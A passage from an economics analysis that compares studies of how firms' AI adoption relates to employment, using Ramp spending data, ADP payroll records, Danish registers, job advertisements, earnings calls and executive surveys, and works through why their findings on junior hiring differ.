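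Suppose five bookkeeping firms each have 100 employees and 1,000 clients, or 10 clients per employee. One firm adopts AI, which lets each employee serve 12 clients. It cuts its prices and gains 320 clients, so it needs 110 employees. The effect on total employment depends on where the new clients come from.

| Source of the 320 clients | Staff at the adopter | Staff at the four rivals | Total staff |
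|---|---|---|---|
| All from rivals | 110 | 368 | 478 |
| 100 from rivals, 220 new to the market | 110 | 390 | 500 |
| All new to the market | 110 | 400 | 510 |

The adopter grows by 10 percent in every case, so researchers can't distinguish the cases by studying adopters' headcount. But total employment falls by 22 jobs in the first case and rises by 10 in the last. It rises only if fewer than 100 of the 320 clients came from rivals.

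Lost business could also distort the estimate. If the comparison firms were the rivals in the first row, which each shrank to 92 employees, the gap with the adopter would be about 20 percent, twice the adopter's actual growth. The distortion is probably small in the Ramp study, because its comparison firms are spread over many markets and few are likely to compete directly with the adopters.

Raymond and Dillon give the same warning about their own results. If adopters expand at competitors' expense, the effect on the whole market could be worse than the effect on adopters. But people the adopters don't hire may find work elsewhere.

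Kharazian told Fortune that the study found neither job gains nor broad job loss outside the high-intensity group. This is some evidence against the idea that firms generally cut staff once they buy AI. It doesn't address Brynjolfsson's point about firms that haven't adopted AI, since the light spenders are adopters too. The study uses never-adopters only as a benchmark, so it can't estimate how many jobs they lost to competitors. The median never-adopter still grew by 1.6 percent a year, but it might have grown faster if its rivals hadn't bought AI.

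Such losses would also be too small for the study to detect. The high-intensity adopters had about 44,000 employees before adoption, so a 10.2 percent gain is roughly 4,500 jobs. The never-adopters had about 1.65 million employees. Even if they lost 3.2 jobs for each one gained, as in the worst case above, their staff would have shrunk by less than 1 percent.

Light spenders may have lost more jobs than Kharazian's reply suggests. They employed about 768,000 people, and the margin of error runs from a loss of about 28,000 jobs to a gain of 20,000. This range is rough because it applies the average percentage change to firms of every size. Still, "no broad job loss" is compatible with losses several times as large as the heavy spenders' gain. Roetzer makes a similar point with a hypothetical company of 50,000 people that cuts a fifth of its staff. Those 10,000 lost jobs would be more than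 twice the combined gain at the study's heavy spenders.

Economy-wide figures showed little sign of heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI by the summer of 2026. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. These figures are too coarse to show whether adopters' new jobs came at the expense of other firms.

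The same brief lists the Ramp result among its evidence that AI isn't reducing overall employment, and Kharazian wrote in his newsletter that AI isn't killing jobs, "at least not in the overall sense". Brynjolfsson's objection applies to both claims, because growth at adopters alone can't support a conclusion about total employment. A better test would compare total employment in industries or cities where many firms adopted AI early with those where few did, since that would also count jobs at firms that lost business.

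## Payroll records, public registers and executive surveys

Economists have also looked for AI's effect on jobs in payroll records, job advertisements, government registers, earnings calls and surveys of executives. None of these sources combines a firm's AI spending per employee with its headcount over time, so economists cannot use them to repeat the Ramp–Revelio study exactly. But they cover larger firms and more of the economy, and some contradict the study's findings.

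### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment among young people comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's clients, who together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure score and compared workers of the same age.

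Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it rose about 10 percent. Young workers in exposed occupations are therefore 19 percent below where they would be had they kept pace with the others:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

About half of that gap is a fall in jobs, and the rest is job growth these workers missed. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent.

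The gap has widened steadily, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. That looks a little like the slow rise at Ramp's heavy spenders, but here time is measured from ChatGPT's release for all employers. ADP's records don't show which employers use AI, so the economists can't tell how long after adoption a firm changes its hiring, or whether heavier users change it more. They could only look at the kind of use. Using data on conversations with the AI model Claude, they found the declines in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the AI, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly work alongside it.

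Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) give several reasons for caution in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August revision. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive rather than causal. *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) also lists research that attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work, although the payroll gap remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for it.

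Earlier versions of the payroll study emphasised an estimate that also adjusted for changes at each firm. It put the decline at 16 percent as of September 2025, and Kharazian and colleagues cite that figure as the most direct evidence before their own. But the adjustment removes any growth that young workers in exposed jobs share with the rest of a firm's staff. If AI led a firm to add 10 percent to every kind of job, the Ramp–Revelio method would record that 10 percent gain, while the adjusted payroll estimate would show no change. The new 19 percent figure does not include this adjustment.

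### How heavy adopters could hire while young workers lose ground

Kharazian told Christopher that both findings can be true, because the Stanford study covered the whole labour market, not only firms that use AI. He said hiring of young people may be weak overall but strong at firms that use AI intensely.

A gain at Ramp's heavy spenders is compatible with a much larger shortfall in the payroll records. The heavy spenders had about 16,500 entry-level employees before adoption, so a 12 percent gain is about 2,000 jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks a similar ADP sample of 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers in November 2022, about 340,000 of them aged 22 to 25. If two-thirds of these young workers were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, as was true of workers of all ages, a 19 percent shortfall is roughly 45,000 jobs, more than 20 times the gain at Ramp's heavy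 spenders.

The studies also count different people. An entry-level employee in the Ramp–Revelio study can be 50 years old and work in an occupation with little exposure to AI. Entry-level engineers are probably the closest match to Stanford's group, and their numbers were 6.3 percent higher at heavy spenders than at later adopters. That result is one of the study's cleaner estimates because none of the 11 months before adoption was flagged.

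Even so, heavy spenders and later adopters could both be employing fewer junior engineers than before. If heavy spenders cut them by 4 percent and later adopters by 10 percent, the method would show a gain of about 6.7 percent for heavy spenders.

The firms in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample were also larger, averaging at least 184 employees, compared with 27 at Ramp's heavy spenders. Because the sample follows a fixed set of firms, it excludes start-ups founded after it begins. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they note that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses.

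Kharazian's explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because it leaves open which firms stopped hiring young people. They could be firms that don't use AI. In that case, AI may not be the cause, or these firms may be losing business to AI users, as Brynjolfsson has suggested. They could also be firms that spend lightly on AI. Ramp's light spenders had nearly 400,000 entry-level employees, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a loss of about 5 percent, or some 20,000 jobs.

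### Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots

Danish data can help with this question because they show both which employers lost young workers and which adopted AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to government records, which cover everyone's monthly earnings, hours and employer through December 2024 and don't depend on people updating a profile.

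The economists compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. This supports Kharazian's claim that AI users aren't responsible for the weak hiring of young people. However, these workplaces didn't grow faster either, and their total employment, wage bills and hiring of young workers changed in line with those of other workplaces.

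The estimates for individual workers' earnings and hours were also close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 2 percent.

The Danish data are also the most direct outside check on whether heavier use matters. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use, and 29 percent of those also provided training and a company chatbot. Where employers did all three, 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 28 percent used one every day. Where employers did none, the figures were about 41 and 7 percent. Employment didn't change at workplaces that did all three, and earnings and hours didn't change for daily users. If Kharazian's minimum level of use applied to Danish chatbots, at least some of these workplaces should have been above it.

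The result is less informative about the delay because the comparison starts in November 2022, not when each employer began encouraging chatbots. An employer that began in mid-2024 would have had only about six months of data afterwards, and Ramp's heavy spenders were just 7.4 percent ahead at six months. The surveys also asked about chatbots, while Kharazian and his co-authors attribute the growth at heavy spenders to more advanced tools.

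Danish workers' reports do resemble the early part of a learning curve. About 8 percent of chatbot users whose employer took no initiative had taken on new tasks because of the tools, compared with about 17 percent of those whose employer did. The most common new task was fitting chatbots into the workplace, and 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other work. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some employers may be in the low part of a productivity J-curve. They also point out that many workers already report large time savings, which makes delay a less convincing explanation for the lack of any effect on jobs.

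### Junior staff at firms that advertised for AI specialists

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) conflicts most sharply with the Ramp–Revelio study, though it also uses Revelio's profiles. The May 2026 version covers 281,111 US firms and counts a firm as an adopter once it has advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. To find these advertisements, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched nearly 200 million postings for words such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to separate the integration jobs from passing mentions. By March 2025, 10,433 firms, or 3.7 percent, had qualified.

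Junior employment at these adopters fell by about 9 percent relative to non-adopters within six quarters of early 2023, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Juniors made up 41 percent of adopters' staff, so a 9 percent fall would lower total headcount by nearly 4 percent if nothing else changed. As in the payroll data, the main cause was less hiring, and junior staff at adopters became less likely to leave.

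In a second analysis, the two economists aligned firms by the date of their first advertisement, using the same method as the Ramp–Revelio study. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after adoption and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. The delay is about as long as the one at Ramp's customers, but it was followed by a decline in employment instead of growth.

An advertisement shows only roughly when a firm began using AI, as the economists acknowledge. It might appear long after employees started using the tools, or well before the new specialist changes anything. The date matters because junior employment at these firms began to fall in early 2023, when most of them hadn't yet advertised. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. If so, firms that advertised in 2024 should have been losing junior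 staff beforehand, but the second analysis found no significant difference in the eight quarters before adoption.

The conflict with Ramp's result doesn't come from how the studies define junior employees, because both count the lowest two levels of Revelio's seniority scale. Errors in the profiles don't explain it either, since they would affect both studies. The choice of comparison firms also doesn't explain it, because entry-level employment at Ramp's heavy spenders was still 11.5 percent higher when Kharazian and colleagues compared them with never-adopters.

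The remaining differences are in the firms themselves and in how each study decides which ones have adopted AI. Adopters in the advertising study averaged 546 employees, about 20 times as many as Ramp's heavy spenders. A 27-person company that buys coding agents for its engineers and never advertises for an AI specialist would be a heavy spender in Ramp's data and a non-adopter in the advertising study. A bank that hires a team to automate document review would be an adopter in the advertising study, but it might be a light spender in Ramp's data if most of its AI spending went to salaries and cloud computing.

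The two rules may also select firms with different purposes. A firm that recruits someone to put AI into its workflows has probably found work it wants to automate, while one that buys subscriptions may only want its staff to get more done. There is a little evidence for the first claim. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do disappeared faster from adopters' junior job advertisements than from other firms', though the difference was only marginally significant.

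Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements capture the use of general tools such as chatbots, which need no specialist to install. That seems right, but it is more a reason to interpret the advertising study's result narrowly than to dismiss it. The main effect of employees using AI without their firm organising it would be to count some AI-using firms as non-adopters, and Hosseini and Lichtinger expect this to make the measured decline too small.

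### Listed companies and their earnings calls

Results for large companies also point towards slower hiring. Rice and Guerrini (2026) studied 13,331 listed companies worldwide from 2010 to 2025 in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, presented in June at a Bank of Finland conference. They measured adoption using earnings calls, in which managers discuss financial results with investors. They used a language model to classify whether each statement about AI described something the company was actually doing, and its classifications matched those of human readers on 87 percent of 500 test sentences. They counted a company as an adopter once it reported using AI in two consecutive quarters.

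The researchers matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that never satisfied this rule. After late 2022, adopters' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that of their matches. Before then, the estimated slowdown was 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Rice and Guerrini conclude that the pattern changed after ChatGPT, when AI began to replace labour. The employment estimates are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they differ by less than half a point and the margin of error on the difference is about one point.

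Over the whole period, the slowdown reached about one percentage point within a year of adoption and lasted at least three years. Part of that build-up arises because the researchers compare each quarter's headcount with the same quarter a year earlier. Even if a company cut its hiring on the day it adopted AI, the full effect would take four quarters to appear, so the gradual start is not good evidence of a learning period.

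A slowdown of 0.7 percentage points a year adds up to about 1.4 percent fewer staff after two years, or an average gap of 0.7 percent over the period. The estimate for Ramp's light spenders was −0.6 percent, which is too imprecise for the match to mean much, but the two results don't conflict.

The result for US technology companies is harder to reconcile with Ramp's. Their employment growth slowed by 1.35 points after adoption, compared with 0.76 points among all other companies. In Ramp's data, heavy spenders had the clearest job gains in the Information sector. Listed technology companies are much larger than the firms in Ramp's data, and many of them hired heavily in 2021, so both results could be correct for the firms they cover.

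Earnings calls are a poor measure of how heavily companies use AI. When Rice and Guerrini counted only statements that the model classified with at least 90 percent confidence, the estimated slowdown roughly doubled in their simpler before-and-after comparison, from 1.4 to 2.7 points. The researchers attribute the increase to fewer classification errors, though it might mean that companies more committed to AI slowed hiring more. Another possible explanation for the whole result is that managers who are about to cut staff talk about AI because investors like to hear it. The slides list unobserved restructuring plans among the study's weaknesses.

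### What executives expect

Near the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 financial executives how AI was changing their companies and what they expected in 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). They describe adoption as widespread but shallow, with most spending going to subscriptions, services and training. The median company with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $357 per employee in 2026, while the median larger company expected to spend $258.

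Those amounts come to about $30 and $21 a month. The spending these economists call shallow is thus close to the $33.67 average of Ramp's heavy spenders, though the economists' figure also includes training, hardware and in-house development.

The executives expected AI to reduce total US employment by a little under 0.4 percent in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs. Larger companies expected to cut 0.7 percent of their staff because of AI, and smaller ones expected to add 0.08 percent. The direction fits the Ramp–Revelio study, where only the group of mostly small firms grew, but the sizes are very different. Small companies whose spending was not far below that of Ramp's heavy spenders expected AI to add fewer than one job per thousand, while the heavy spenders were 20.7 percent ahead after a year.

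Some of that difference comes from the question. The averages include companies that don't use AI, and an executive might credit new hires to a successful product without thinking of the AI that helped to build it. Respondents also chose from broad ranges, so a small change might have been counted as none. And if hiring takes 6 to 12 months to respond, some of it would fall after 2026. Even so, if AI were the main reason for a 20 percent lead in headcount, more executives would probably have noticed. The survey therefore gives some support to the suspicion that funding or other growth plans explain part of Ramp's result.

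The executives mostly agree with Kharazian about how AI helps companies. Productivity gains were largest at companies that used AI to develop products or reach customers, and these companies reported higher revenue without sizeable job cuts. Companies that stressed efficiency and lower labour costs were more likely to expect cuts, especially in routine clerical work. But overall, executives expected revenue per employee to rise by about 1.8 percent in 2026 with almost no change in staff, so most of the benefit would be higher sales per person rather than new jobs.

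The survey offers indirect support for a delay. Executives said that AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by more than their revenue and staffing figures implied. The gains they reported for 2025 were close to what their revenue and staffing forecasts implied for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues read this as a lag of about a year between better work and higher sales, which would fit a further lag before hiring. The pattern could also mean that executives overestimate both what AI has done and what it will do.

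Whether a company invested in AI at all mattered more to its productivity gains than how much it spent, which made only a modest difference. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern expected if gains required a minimum level of use, although the outcome here is productivity and Ramp's is headcount.

### Firms that cut spending on freelancers

In his January study, Stevens linked AI adoption to lower spending on freelancers. Of the Ramp customers that had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, more than half were spending nothing there by the second quarter of 2025. Across all the firms he studied, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

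Firms that had relied most on freelancers also started spending on AI earlier. Stevens's figure of three cents more spent on AI for each dollar less spent on freelancers applies only to these firms. The figure for the next most reliant group was 30 cents, and he thinks the true one lies in between. He counted only payments to the two AI companies, not payments to other vendors or the employee time needed to do the work in-house.

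Total spending on the marketplaces began to shrink only by the third quarter of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release. This was also a long delay, but in cutting paid work rather than adding jobs.

The link to AI is also less certain than the three-cent figure suggests. Freelance projects are often short, so many firms that hired freelancers in early 2022 would have stopped by 2025 anyway. Firms that spent an unusually large share on freelancers in one quarter would also tend to spend less later. Stevens notes that the firms most reliant on freelancers had spent even more in late 2021, so their spending was already falling before ChatGPT came out.

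Even if AI caused the whole decline, headcount could still have grown, because it excludes freelancers. But at most firms the savings could have paid for very few new employees, since the marketplaces accounted for well under 1 percent of total spending. Stevens is clear that his results can't be used to draw conclusions about total employment.

### Where the studies really disagree

The table compares the studies that measured actual employment.

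| Study | Firms | Sign of AI use | Last staff figures used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | Ramp customers in the US | Payments to AI vendors | November 2025 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP clients in the US | None; exposure scores for occupations | June 2026 |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US firms that advertise jobs online | One advertisement for an AI specialist | March 2025 |
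| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces | Workers' reports of their employer's policy | December 2024 |
| Rice and Guerrini | Listed companies worldwide | AI use reported in two quarters in a row | December 2025 |

The payroll study differs from Ramp's mainly in comparing occupations rather than firms. Job prospects for young programmers could worsen nationally while a few thousand small companies hire junior staff. For similar reasons, the slowdown at listed companies and the fall in freelance spending are compatible with Ramp's result.

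Timing may account for some of the gap between Ramp's result and the Danish one. Ramp's estimates for a year or more after adoption depend partly on hiring in 2025, which the Danish records don't cover. Kharazian and his co-authors could check this by ending their data in December 2024. If the firms that adopted in 2023 were already far ahead by then, the later period wouldn't explain why Danish employers saw no similar gain.

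Besides Ramp's, only the advertising and earnings-call studies follow firms from their own adoption dates. In both, employment fell within about a year. That timing makes a delay of some months look normal, but the fall doesn't support the idea that firms first learn to use AI and then hire. The link between spending and job growth has even less outside support. In the Danish study, which comes closest to testing it, employers that did the most to promote chatbots had no more job growth than the rest.

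One study finds about 12 percent more junior staff at adopting firms and the other about 8 percent fewer, although both use the same data supplier, the same seniority scale and a similar method. Firm size seems the most likely reason, since small companies have more room to expand and large ones have more routine junior work to automate. Neither study reports the change in junior staff at adopters of the same size under each definition of adoption, which would resolve the disagreement.

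Revelio has the job advertisements and Ramp has the payment records, so their economists could apply both definitions of AI adoption to the same firms. If heavy spenders that advertised for AI specialists cut junior staff while other heavy spenders added them, the two studies' results would differ because they captured different ways of using AI. If both groups added junior staff, the decline in the advertising study would have to come from larger firms, the earlier period or something other than AI.
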